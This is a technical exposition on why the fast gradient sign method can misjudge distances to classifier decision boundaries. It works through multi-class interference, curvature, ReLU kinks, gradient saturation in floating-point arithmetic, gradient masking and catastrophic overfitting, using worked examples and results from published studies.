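FGSM's direction also depends on the scale of the logits, which doesn't affect where the boundary is. If all three logits in the example are multiplied by 0.9, every input keeps its class, but the probabilities move closer together, class 2 gains weight, and both entries of the gradient turn negative. FGSM then steps towards class 2 and crosses the boundary at 0.4. Croce and Hein point out that rescaling the logits changes the cross-entropy gradient but not the classifier's decisions. A large factor has the opposite effect, because it gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring rival. *Adversarial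 Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives this limit and calls it a "label-flip" direction. In the example, the highest-scoring rival is class 1, so FGSM steps the wrong way for every factor above $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$.

Even when FGSM steps toward the nearest rival class, a third class can change the sign of some coordinates and make the step reach the boundary later. Suppose the nearest rival has a gradient difference of $(3, -1, 2)$ and trails by 1.2, so its boundary is $1.2/6 = 0.2$ away. Suppose another class has a gradient difference of $(-1, 4, 1)$ and 0.3 times the nearest rival's probability. The probability-weighted sum is then proportional to $(2.7, 0.2, 2.3)$, and its second coordinate has the wrong sign. Along the resulting step, the nearest rival gains $3 - 1 + 2 = 4$ per unit of distance instead of 6, so the step crosses the boundary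 at 0.3. In general, let $v$ be the nearest rival's gradient difference and $w$ the share of $\sum_i |v_i|$ from coordinates with the wrong sign. The ray meets that rival's flat boundary at $1/(1-2w)$ times the true distance if $w < 1/2$, and never meets it otherwise.

### Choosing the nearest rival

For a linear classifier the repair is simple. An input leaves its class as soon as any one rival overtakes, so the nearest-boundary distance is the smallest of the distances to the individual rivals. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this to choose a direction. In the max norm, their rule computes

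$$\frac{f_c(x) - f_k(x)}{\sum_i |\partial_i f_k(x) - \partial_i f_c(x)|}$$

for every rival $k$ (here $\partial_i$ is the derivative with respect to coordinate $i$), picks the rival with the smallest value, and steps along the signs of that rival's gradient difference. In the three-class example the values are 0.5 and 0.4. The rule picks class 2, and a step of 0.45 in its direction succeeds. The repaired step is exact for linear classifiers with any number of classes. For a network, the same quantities are distances to the boundaries of a linear approximation, so the choice of rival is only as good as that approximation.

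The repair takes more computation because the rule needs the gradient of every logit, while FGSM needs only one gradient per point. With ten classes, that means ten backward passes per point, or a million gradients for a sample of 100,000 points.

A fix that needs less computation is to replace cross-entropy with the margin loss, which involves only the predicted class and whichever rival currently scores highest. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) argues that cross-entropy gives several weighted directions at once, which makes it hard to concentrate on one. In attacks that take many steps, this can make the search move from one rival to another. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) calls this problem class drift, and the margin loss avoids it. But the highest-scoring rival need not be the nearest. In the three-class example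 it is class 1, so a sign step on the margin loss fails at 0.45, as FGSM does.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, measured the difference between these two ways of choosing a rival. They prove that, for nonlinear networks too, the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of the distances to each rival's boundary, so the problem always splits into two-class problems. Both of their methods compute gradients at $x$ and then look for a crossing along a fixed ray. One follows a ray for only the highest-scoring rival, and the other follows a ray for each rival and keeps the shortest result. Both use the Euclidean norm and omit the sign function. The averages below cover correctly classified test images fairly close to the boundary, and "best known" is the smallest distance that any of three stronger attacks found.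 GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, and the other sets have ten.

| Test set | Highest-scoring rival | Every rival | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.645 | 1.467 | 1.172 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.455 | 0.385 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.508 | 0.483 | 0.283 |
| GTSRB | 2.221 | 1.667 | 1.204 |

Checking every rival class shortened the average distance by a quarter on GTSRB but by only 5% on CIFAR-10, where it was still 71% above the best known distance. Most of the excess on CIFAR-10 therefore has another source, and the obvious candidate is the network's nonlinearity between the image and the boundary.

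A second sign of this is that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get every image misclassified with FGSM on some datasets, however large they made $\varepsilon$. Having several classes cannot explain this alone, because in a linear classifier with any number of classes, the FGSM ray always leaves the predicted class eventually. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the input there, so once it starts to rise along a ray, it keeps rising without limit. As long as the predicted class is in front, its probability is at least $1/C$ among $C$ classes, so the loss is at most $\ln C$. The loss eventually exceeds that bound, and the class must have lost its lead by then. In the experiments, therefore, either the networks bent away from their linear approximation or some of the gradients were zero.

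### How curvature changes the length of the step

Curvature can be studied by itself with two classes, using the difference of their logits, $F(x) = f_l(x) - f_c(x)$. This difference is negative at the starting point, where its size $m$ is the logit margin, and zero at the boundary. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) gives a detailed theory of what a single gradient step does to such a function. Its application is algorithmic recourse, in which a person whom a model has turned down (for a loan, say) gets advice on what to change to be accepted. The advice that takes the least computation is one step along the gradient. This step is Euclidean and doesn't use the sign function, but most of the reasoning also applies to FGSM.

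Let $a$ be the length of $\nabla F(x)$ and $\hat g$ the unit vector in the same direction. The promised distance, $d_p = m/a$, is how far away the boundary would be if $F$ were linear. Yueksel compares it with two Euclidean distances, the first-crossing distance $d_{\text{ray}}$ along the path $x + t\hat g$ and the nearest-boundary distance $d_*$.

Whether the promised distance is long enough depends on how the path bends. Let $H$ be the Hessian of $F$, which is the matrix of its second derivatives. The curvature along the path at its start is $\kappa = \hat g^\top H \hat g$. At the promised distance the linear part of $F$ has risen by exactly $m$ and cancels the starting value. Only the effect of the bending is left, and it is close to half of $\kappa d_p^2$:

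$$\left|\,F(x + d_p\,\hat g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa d_p^2\,\right| \le \tfrac{1}{6} M d_p^3$$

Here $M$ is an upper limit on how fast the curvature changes along the path. If $\kappa$ is greater than $M d_p/3$, the step ends beyond the boundary. If $\kappa$ is less than $-M d_p/3$, the step stops short. Between those values, the sign of $\kappa$ doesn't determine which happens. Yueksel calls this the signed-curvature criterion. It is a familiar property of Newton's method for solving equations, because the predicted distance is one Newton step.

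Suppose that $m = 1$, $a = 10$ and $\kappa = -40$, and that the curvature stays constant. The promised distance is 0.1, but $F$ is still $-0.2$ there. The boundary is where $-1 + 10t - 20t^2 = 0$, and the smaller root is

$$d_{\text{ray}} = \frac{2 d_p}{1 + \sqrt{1 + 2\kappa d_p/a}} = \frac{0.2}{1 + \sqrt{0.2}} \approx 0.138$$

With a curvature of $-40$, the path is 38% longer than the gradient predicts. With $+40$, the crossing would come early, at about 0.085. With $-60$, there would be no crossing, because $F$ would reach a maximum of about $-0.17$ and then fall. The common approximation for the error, $-\kappa d_p^2/(2a)$, gives only 0.02 for $-40$, where the true error is 0.038. Yueksel shows that this approximation always underestimates the error when the curvature is constant and negative.

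The nearest boundary point may lie in some other direction, so its distance needs a separate bound:

$$|d_* - d_p| \le \frac{L\,d_p^2}{2\gamma}$$

This holds if a ball around $x$ meets several conditions. It must contain both the end of the step and a closest boundary point. Inside it, the curvature in any direction must be at most $L$ in absolute value, and the gradient's norm must be at least $\gamma$. Finally, a path that follows the gradient from the end of the step must reach the boundary without leaving the ball, which Yueksel describes as a strong assumption.

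The distance $d_*$ cannot be much larger than $d_p$, because $F$ differs from zero by at most $L d_p^2/2$ at the end of the step. From there, a path along the gradient changes $F$ by at least $\gamma$ per unit of length, so it reaches the boundary within $L d_p^2/(2\gamma)$. Nor can $d_*$ be much smaller than $d_p$, because $F$ would have to rise faster than the limit on curvature allows. If $F$ in the example varies only along the path, then $L$ is 40 and $\gamma$ is about 4.5, since the slope falls from 10 to 4.5 by the time the path crosses the boundary. The bound is then about 0.045, and the true difference is 0.038.

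The step can fail even when the difference between $d_*$ and $d_p$ is small. On Adult, a set of census records for predicting income, Yueksel's ordinarily trained networks had a modest average difference of 0.07, but the errors were nearly all on the same side, and only 0.3% of the rejected points crossed the boundary within the promised distance.

No correction to the step length that uses only the value and the gradient at $x$ can be right for all functions. With $m = 1$ and $a = 10$ as before, a function with curvature $+40$ and one with curvature $-40$ have the same value and gradient at $x$, so any such rule gives the same length for both. A length below 0.138 does not reach the boundary of the downward-bending function, and a length of 0.138 or more overshoots the other function's boundary by at least 0.053. Yueksel proves more generally that, for curvatures up to $K$ with $K d_p <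 a/2$, the two crossing points are at least $K d_p^2/a$ apart. This is a worst case over functions and does not describe the typical network.

Evaluating $F$ once more, at the promised distance $d_p$, gives an estimate of the curvature, $2F/d_p^2$. In the example with negative curvature, $F$ is $-0.2$ there and the estimate is $-40$, which is exact. If the curvature varies along the path, the estimate is off by at most $M d_p/3$.

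### Testing the criterion on trained networks

Yueksel trained 80 small networks with smooth activation functions, using four datasets, four training methods and five random seeds. Across the networks, the share of rejected points whose step ended beyond the boundary had a correlation of 0.985 with the share whose curvature was positive or zero. The sign of $\kappa$ agreed with the outcome for 94.7% of 24,189 held-out points.

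Despite the correlation, the success rates predicted from curvature were too high on Fashion-MNIST, the only image dataset of the four. For these networks, which separate pullovers from coats, the predicted rate was 8.2 percentage points too high, and for the ordinarily trained ones it was 17.5 points too high. The step on this dataset is longer relative to the changes in curvature, so the value of $\kappa$ at the start is less representative of the rest of the path.

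The criterion may be of little use in deep networks. Yueksel examined ResNet-18 networks on photographs of celebrities' faces. The share of steps that crossed within the promised distance differed from the share with non-negative curvature by 35 percentage points. At least 81% of the points were in the range where the sign of $\kappa$ doesn't determine the outcome. Yueksel states that the criterion "is not established for deep networks".

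The predicted distance and the curvature also depend on the choice of score. An increasing rescaling of $F$ that keeps zero at zero leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but can change the sign of the curvature. On three of the datasets, the success rate of the gradient step ranged from 0 to 1 across a set of such rescalings. FGSM on two classes avoids this problem because a smooth rescaling multiplies the gradient by a positive number. The gradient's signs therefore stay the same, and so does the first boundary crossing in the direction they give.

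### From the gradient direction to the sign direction

Yueksel's argument about the path treats $F$ as a function of the distance $t$ alone, so it works for any fixed direction in which $F$ initially rises. For FGSM the direction is $s = \text{sign}(g)$, where $g$ now stands for $\nabla F(x)$. The slope at the start is

$$A = \sum_i g_i s_i = \sum_i |g_i|$$

and the curvature is $s^\top H s$. The promised distance becomes $m/A$, which is the max-norm distance to the boundary of the linear approximation. If the numbers from the example now describe the sign direction, with $m = 1$, $A = 10$ and $s^\top H s = -40$, FGSM again crosses at 0.138 instead of 0.1.

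Curvature can affect a step in the sign direction more than one in the gradient direction. Since $s$ has Euclidean length $\sqrt n$ (if no entry of $g$ is zero), $s^\top H s$ can be as large as $nL$. When the gradient has entries of equal size, $A$ is $\sqrt n$ times the gradient's length, the predicted max-norm distance is shorter by the same factor, and the worst-case relative error is the same as for the Euclidean step. But if one coordinate accounts for nearly all of the gradient, $A$ is barely larger than $a$, and the worst-case relative error is about $n$ times that of the Euclidean step. FGSM then moves hundreds of coordinates that contribute almost nothing to the slope and may contribute a lot to the curvature. How often this happens is unclear. Mickisch and colleagues cite evidence that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and curved in only a few. That would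 help if $s$ were a typical direction, but $s$ is computed from the gradient, so it may not be one.

Under the linear approximation, a fixed FGSM step should reduce the margin by about $\varepsilon A$, which can be checked from the logits already computed at both ends of the step. If the margin fell by much less, its slope changed along the way, and failing to cross a boundary is weak evidence that none is nearby. The check covers only the path that FGSM took, so it cannot rule out a closer boundary elsewhere in the box.

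### Why a small step reduces the error

FGSM with a fixed $\varepsilon$ takes a step of the same size wherever the boundary is, whereas the recourse step is meant to end at the boundary. FGSM misses a point only if the boundary is within $\varepsilon$ of it and the step does not end beyond the boundary. Curvature can cause such a miss only for points whose distance to the boundary is close enough to $\varepsilon$, and one can calculate how close.

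Let $B$ be the largest absolute value of $v^\top H v$ over all inputs in the box and all vectors $v$ with entries between −1 and 1. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at max-norm distance $d \le \varepsilon$.

1. Some change of size $d$ raises $F$ from $-m$ to zero. The linear part can contribute at most $Ad$ and the curvature at most $Bd^2/2$, so $m \le Ad + Bd^2/2$.
2. The FGSM step raises $F$ by at least $A\varepsilon - B\varepsilon^2/2$.
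3. FGSM therefore succeeds if $A\varepsilon - B\varepsilon^2/2$ exceeds $Ad + Bd^2/2$. Since $d$ is at most $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

$$d < \varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{B\varepsilon}{A}\right)$$

FGSM misses only points whose distance from the boundary is just below $\varepsilon$, in the top fraction $B\varepsilon/A$ of the range from 0 to $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, randomly sampled points near a smooth boundary have distances spread almost evenly over that range, so FGSM misses at most about $B\varepsilon/A$ of them. This fraction is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $A/B$.

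With $A = 10$ and $B = 40$, a step of 0.1 could miss points more than 0.06 from the boundary, up to 40% of those within range. A step of 0.003 could miss at most 1.2%, and a step of 0.0003 at most 0.12%. Burfitt and colleagues use steps from 0.0003 to 0.003, so curvature probably does less harm in their measurements than in attacks with a step of 0.25. But these values of $A$ and $B$ are invented. A real network may have a much larger $B$, especially because some kinds of training make the loss bend sharply around the data, and $A$ may be close to zero at some points.

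Brau and colleagues prove a related result for the Euclidean norm. For a smooth two-class function whose gradient is never zero on the boundary, there is a layer around the boundary in which the first crossing along the gradient is at most $2\cos\alpha$ times as far away as the nearest boundary point. The angle $\alpha$ can be anything below 45 degrees, so the factor lies between $\sqrt 2$ and 2. The guaranteed width of this layer is proportional to the smallest gradient divided by the largest curvature, the same kind of ratio as $A/B$. They also estimated the width by searching toward every rival class and finding the test image closest to the boundary for which the ratio of the two distances exceeded 1.46. That image was 0.59 from the boundary on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST. These estimates can only be too large, because they come from a sample of images.

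A smaller step is less effective against the errors that come from several classes. It makes FGSM less likely to step toward the wrong class, because at a point very close to the boundary with class $l$, the model gives $l$ almost the same probability as the predicted class. A third class can then outweigh $l$ only if it also scores high or has a much steeper gradient. But some coordinates can still have the wrong sign at any distance. In the example where the crossing came at 0.3 instead of 0.2, reducing the nearest rival's deficit from 1.2 to 0.012 while keeping the third class's probability at 0.3 times that rival's changes the distances to 0.003 and 0.002, and the ratio is still 1.5. If every point near some stretch of boundary had this problem, FGSM would find only two thirds of the points within $\varepsilon$ of that stretch, however small $\varepsilon$ was.

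### Kinks in ReLU networks

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero at almost every input, because the network is linear around each such input. Yueksel used smooth activation functions for this reason. A formula based on $\kappa$ would wrongly predict no error for a ReLU network, because it leaves out the kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the slope jumps.

Suppose $F(t) = -1 + 10t - 6\,\text{ReLU}(t - 0.06)$ along a path, with the boundary at $F = 0$. The slope at the start is 10, so the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.1. At $t = 0.06$ a unit switches on and the slope drops to 4, so the path doesn't reach the boundary until $t = 0.16$. If the unit's coefficient were $-12$ instead of $-6$, the slope would turn negative and the path would never reach the boundary. The unit is inactive at the start, so it contributes nothing to the gradient there, and computing the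 gradient more precisely would not reveal it.

Kinks can also spoil the direction. Consider two inputs with

$$F(u) = -0.3 + 2u_1 + u_2 + 10\,\text{ReLU}(-u_2 - 0.04)$$

At the origin the gradient is $(2, 1)$, so FGSM increases both coordinates and reaches the boundary at a step size of 0.1. If the first coordinate increases and the second decreases, $F$ rises more slowly at first, but the unit switches on beyond 0.04 and the path reaches the boundary at about 0.064. An FGSM step of 0.08 therefore fails, although the input $(0.08, -0.08)$ is in the other class. With a step of 0.03, the whole box lies inside one linear region, so FGSM's failure correctly indicates that there is no boundary within 0.03.

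The guarantee for two-class networks therefore needs the entire box to be in one linear region, not just the path from $x$ to $a$. In the last example, that path crosses no kink, but FGSM still misses the nearer boundary.

In a large network, few boxes may meet this condition. Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 1,000 units whose kinks lie at independent distances from $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A box with $\varepsilon = 0.003$ would then contain three kinks on average, and only about 5% of boxes would contain none. With $\varepsilon = 0.0003$, about 74% would contain none.

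A kink in the box doesn't have to cause a miss, because one unit among thousands may hardly change the slope. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the gradient of $F$ changes anywhere in the box, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the gradient's entries. A change of size $d$ to the input can then raise $F$ by at most $(A + \Delta)d$, and the FGSM step raises it by at least $(A - \Delta)\varepsilon$. FGSM is certain to succeed if

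$$d < \varepsilon\,\frac{A - \Delta}{A + \Delta}$$

With $A = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the method can miss only points in the outer tenth of the range. In the two-input example, $A = 3$ and $\Delta = 10$, so there is no guarantee.

With smooth curvature, $\Delta$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ at every point. This doesn't hold for kinks, because a unit that changes the slope by 10 still changes it by 10 if its kink is inside the smaller box. But a smaller box contains fewer kinks, so the share of near-boundary points with a harmful kink nearby should fall as $\varepsilon$ does. The error at the points that still have one can be as large as before. For a fixed two-class network whose gradient doesn't vanish near the boundary, the detection rate should still approach 100% as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. How small $\varepsilon$ must be to get close to 100% depends on how densely the harmful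 kinks are packed around the boundary, which varies between trained networks.

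## Gradients that vanish or mislead

The three-class and kink examples show that a correctly computed gradient can still move FGSM in the wrong direction. The gradient can fail for two other reasons. When a network is very confident, the gradient can be so small that the computer rounds some or all of it to zero. When a network has been trained on examples generated by FGSM, the gradient can be large but carry almost no information about where the boundary is.

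### How confidence shrinks the gradient

Grouped by class, the input gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \left(p_k(x) - 1[k = y]\right)\nabla f_k(x)$$

Here $1[k = y]$ is 1 if $k$ is the label and 0 otherwise. FGSM uses the predicted class $c$ as the label, so the coefficient of $c$ is $-(1 - p_c)$ and the coefficient of every other class $k$ is $p_k$. As $p_c$ approaches 1, all of these coefficients approach zero, which is called saturation.

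With two classes and a logit margin of $m$, both coefficients have size $1/(1 + e^m)$. That is 0.12 at a margin of 2, about 0.00005 at a margin of 10 and about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ at a margin of 17. Coefficients this small cause problems only because of rounding, since in exact arithmetic the signs would stay the same.

Networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. It can store $4 \times 10^{-8}$, but adding that number to 1 gives exactly 1. Softmax involves this kind of sum. A program normally subtracts the largest logit from every logit first, so for two classes it computes $p_c = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. The gradient deteriorates in stages as the margin $m$ grows.

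- At a margin of 15, the coefficient of the predicted class is already about 17% too large.
- Above a margin of about 17, $p_c$ is exactly 1, so the coefficient of the predicted class is exactly zero. The rival's coefficient is still accurate.
- Somewhere between 87 and 104, depending on how the hardware treats extremely small numbers, the rival's coefficient also becomes zero. FGSM then adds zero to every coordinate and returns the input it started from.

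The middle stage is easy to overlook because the gradient isn't zero. The predicted class's term is missing, so FGSM raises the rival's logit as fast as it can without accounting for the step's effect on the predicted class. Suppose the margin is 20, the rival's gradient is $(1000, 1000)$ and the predicted class's gradient is $(3000, -1000)$. The difference is $(-2000, 2000)$, so the right step lowers the first coordinate, raises the second and reaches the boundary at 0.005. Without the predicted class's term, FGSM raises both coordinates. Both logits then rise by 2,000 per unit of distance, so the margin stays at 20 and no step size reaches the boundary. If the two classes' gradients are exact opposites, losing the term doesn't change the signs.

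The standard cross-entropy functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow don't avoid this. They take logits as input and guard against overflow, but they still compute the label's coefficient by subtracting 1 from a probability. Some other code clips a stored probability to, say, at most $1 - 10^{-7}$ before taking its logarithm. Clipping has a derivative of zero beyond its limit, so with that code the whole gradient can disappear at a margin of about 16.

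Lower precision makes the gradient vanish at smaller margins. If all the arithmetic were in 16-bit, the predicted class's term would vanish at a margin of about 8 and the whole gradient at about 17. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained their networks partly in 16-bit arithmetic but always tested them in 32-bit, because imprecise gradients can make a network look more robust than it is.

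### Which points saturation can hide

Burfitt and colleagues encountered vanishing gradients in their experiments. When they trained networks for many epochs (passes through the training data) beyond the point of lowest test loss, points not close to the decision boundary became increasingly likely to have tiny gradients, many of which were computed as exactly zero. They found this made FGSM much less effective around points that weren't chosen to be reasonably near the training data, and they advise using another attack there. They don't give the number of affected points in this remark.

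For a measurement with a small fixed step, what matters is whether any of the affected points were within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Let $S$ be the largest value, anywhere in the box around $x$, of the sum of the absolute entries of the margin's gradient. The margin here is the one between the predicted class and the class on the other side of the nearest boundary. Along the straight line from $x$ to that boundary, the margin falls from $m$ to zero, and it can fall by at most $S$ per unit of max-norm distance. So if the boundary is within $\varepsilon$,

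$$m \le \varepsilon S$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a point near the boundary can have a margin of 17 only if $S$ is at least 17,000, an average of about 5.5 per input. The table gives the figures for other step sizes and for a margin of 87, where the whole gradient may start to round to zero.

| Step size ε | Smallest S for a margin of 17 | Average per input | Smallest S for a margin of 87 | Average per input |
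|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 56,700 | 18.4 | 290,000 | 94 |
| 0.001 | 17,000 | 5.5 | 87,000 | 28 |
| 0.003 | 5,700 | 1.8 | 29,000 | 9.4 |
| 8/255 | 540 | 0.18 | 2,800 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 68 | 0.02 | 350 | 0.11 |

A network whose margin falls from 10 to zero over a step of 8/255 has an average slope of about 320 along that step. For a saturated point with a margin of 17 to reach the decision boundary at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the slope would have to be roughly fifty times steeper, but at a step of 0.25 a slope of 320 is more than enough.

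Most of the zero gradients that Burfitt and colleagues saw probably did little harm at steps of 0.003 or less. A point whose gradient is exactly zero because of saturation is almost certainly farther than that from the boundary, so FGSM should not flip it. The zeros do make it hard to measure how far away such a point is, because a search along the ray needs a direction and a zero gradient doesn't provide one.

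Long training could change this conclusion by making the network steeper. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it on correctly classified images by increasing their margins, most simply by scaling up all the logits. Doubling the logits leaves the boundary where it was but doubles both $m$ and $S$, so more of the points within $\varepsilon$ have margins above 17. If the slope were 34,000 everywhere near a boundary, then at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ every point in the outer half of the range would have a margin above 17, and FGSM might step in the wrong direction from any of them. Measuring $\sum_i |\partial_i (f_c - f_l)|$ at some of the sampled points is safer than assuming it is small, because the slope depends so much on the network.

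### Using the logit margin as the loss

The margin loss, $f_l(x) - f_c(x)$, where $l$ is the highest-scoring rival, fixes this problem. Its gradient, $\nabla f_l(x) - \nabla f_c(x)$, has no probability factor, so it doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. In the example above, the gradient is $(-2000, 2000)$ at any margin, and FGSM takes the right step. Computing it still takes only one backward pass per point.

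With two classes, the margin loss and cross-entropy give the same gradient signs in exact arithmetic, so switching to the margin loss can only help. With more classes, the margin loss can still lead to a step toward the wrong class, as in the three-class example, but rescaling the logits doesn't change that step.

If a network's last layer is softmax, the margin has to come from the logits, which are the scores before that layer. Subtracting log-probabilities also works if the program computes them from the logits rather than from probabilities that have already rounded to 0 or 1.

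Another option is 64-bit arithmetic, in which the predicted class's term stays nonzero up to a margin of about 37 and the gradient itself up to about 700. Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax also prevents saturation, but with more than two classes it can change the direction of the step.

A margin loss doesn't help if the logits themselves are flat. When every unit in some layer of a ReLU network is inactive, the logits stay constant as the input changes until one of those units switches on, so the margin loss has a zero gradient too. Counting the points where the gradient is exactly zero under both losses would separate these cases from the saturated ones.

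### Gradient masking

A gradient can also be large, precisely computed and useless. Researchers found this while studying adversarial training, which tries to make networks more robust by training them on adversarial examples. Ideally, one would find the change within $\varepsilon$ that most raises the loss on each training image, then adjust the weights to lower that loss. Finding that change is too hard in general, so people use the output of an attack instead.

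FGSM requires only one gradient, which makes it attractive for training. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small sign steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and moving any coordinate that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that training with FGSM can produce a bad solution, because the network's weights affect both the loss at the FGSM example and the direction of the step that generates it. Training can reduce this loss by eliminating adversarial examples within $\varepsilon$, but it can also reduce it through a form of gradient masking, in which the loss surface bends around the training images so that the FGSM step lands on a harmless point.

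Tramèr and colleagues found this in an Inception v3 image classifier that Kurakin and colleagues trained on the ImageNet photographs. The adversarial examples used in training came from Step-LL, a targeted version of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table compares this network with an ordinarily trained one. Each attack changes each coordinate by at most 16/256, and the attack results are for 10,000 random test images.

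| Attack | Error, ordinary training | Error, training on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One Step-LL step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half step, then Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two Step-LL steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The training protected the network well against Step-LL alone, which produced an error rate of 26.6%. The error rate rose to 64.8% when the attack first moved every coordinate up or down at random by 8/256 and then took a gradient step of the same size. At least 38% of the images therefore had a misclassified input within 16/256 that a single gradient step did not find. Starting with a random step even worked better than starting with a gradient step, which means that this network's gradients near the images were less useful than random directions.

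These gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10, so saturation cannot explain the result. On 1,000 test images, Step-LL reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, down from 19% for the ordinary network. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step changes (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found sharp curvature right next to the image, which hid the direction in which the loss eventually rose most.

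The ordinary network had a milder form of the problem, since a random first step raised its error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that loss functions are generally less smooth near the data. The random step is an easy check to add to a boundary measurement because it needs no extra gradient. The result stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original point, so any change of class still proves that there is a boundary within that distance.

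Adding the random step to the training attack did not fix the masking. A network trained this way on MNIST correctly classified over 90% of examples from that attack, but only 18.0% of PGD examples. Tramèr and colleagues got better results when they generated some of the training examples using other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained does not affect those examples, so its training cannot weaken them.

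### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can appear suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and tracked its test accuracy. For about 22 epochs, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting.

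Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for what had changed by measuring the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. The average, which they call gradient alignment, is 1 if the loss is linear in the box. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at an image became nearly perpendicular to the gradients a few grey levels away.

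The same thing happened in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Its units were mostly inactive at the original image, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on, so this trained network had the kink problem, with many kinks close to each image. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

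FGSM always ends at a corner of the box, but corners work well as training examples if the attack takes several steps to choose them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved each PGD example to a corner before training on it. The resulting networks had an accuracy of 50.6% under PGD, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training and 0% for FGSM training.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found that collapsed networks also had adversarial examples along the FGSM ray, at distances smaller than $\varepsilon$. Training had used only the point at the end of the step. The network learned to classify that point correctly but began to misclassify points between it and the image. Kim and colleagues took images that the network classified correctly both before and after the full step, and tested 100 points along the step for each image.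 The share of images with at least one error rose when accuracy under PGD collapsed, and returned to zero when the network temporarily recovered.

The next table shows what an FGSM evaluation makes of such networks. The step is 8/255, and the FGSM training includes a random start.

| Test set | Training | No attack | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
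| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM with 3 checkpoints | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | FGSM | 26.2% | 49.0% | 0.0% |

The FGSM-trained networks classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones because the step meant to raise the loss lowers it for many misclassified images and moves them into the right class. When Kim and colleagues attacked only correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, FGSM reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 84.4%. PGD reduced it to about 0.1%, so nearly all of these images had adversarial examples within 8/255, and FGSM found almost none of them.

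Kim and colleagues proposed the "checkpoints" in the table as a remedy. During training, they test a few evenly spaced points along the FGSM step and train on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. This takes extra forward passes but no extra gradient computations. A measurement that searches along the ray would also find these nearby errors, because it tests intermediate points, whereas a fixed step jumps over them.

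Burfitt and colleagues compared networks with different amounts of dropout (randomly disabling units during training) and did not train on adversarial examples, so catastrophic overfitting shouldn't affect their results. But someone who used their method to test whether FGSM training simplifies the boundary could get a badly wrong answer, because a network with catastrophic overfitting might appear to have less boundary near the data than a robust one.

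### Steps that adapt to the curvature

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) studied how a collapsed network responds to FGSM steps of different sizes. In a network trained at 8/255, accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. With steps in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network performs well only at particular step sizes.

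One way to check a set of boundary measurements is to see whether the share of points that FGSM flips falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. If it does, FGSM must be missing points at the larger step. A steady rise doesn't rule out missed points, because the share may still be far too low.

Curvature along the ray causes these swings, and Teymourian and colleagues detect it during training with almost no extra computation. Training already computes one gradient to make the FGSM example and another at that example to update the weights. Extending the second calculation back to the input gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at both ends of the step. The cosine similarity of these two input gradients, which they call PertAlign, falls when the loss surface bends. In one run, the similarity began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from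 accuracy under PGD.

Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the length of the step. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start, $s$ its signs and $g'$ the gradient at the end. The ratio

$$v = \frac{s \cdot g'}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

compares the slope along the ray at the end of the step with the slope at the start. If the slope changes at a constant rate over a step of length $\alpha_0$, it reaches zero at

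$$\frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}$$

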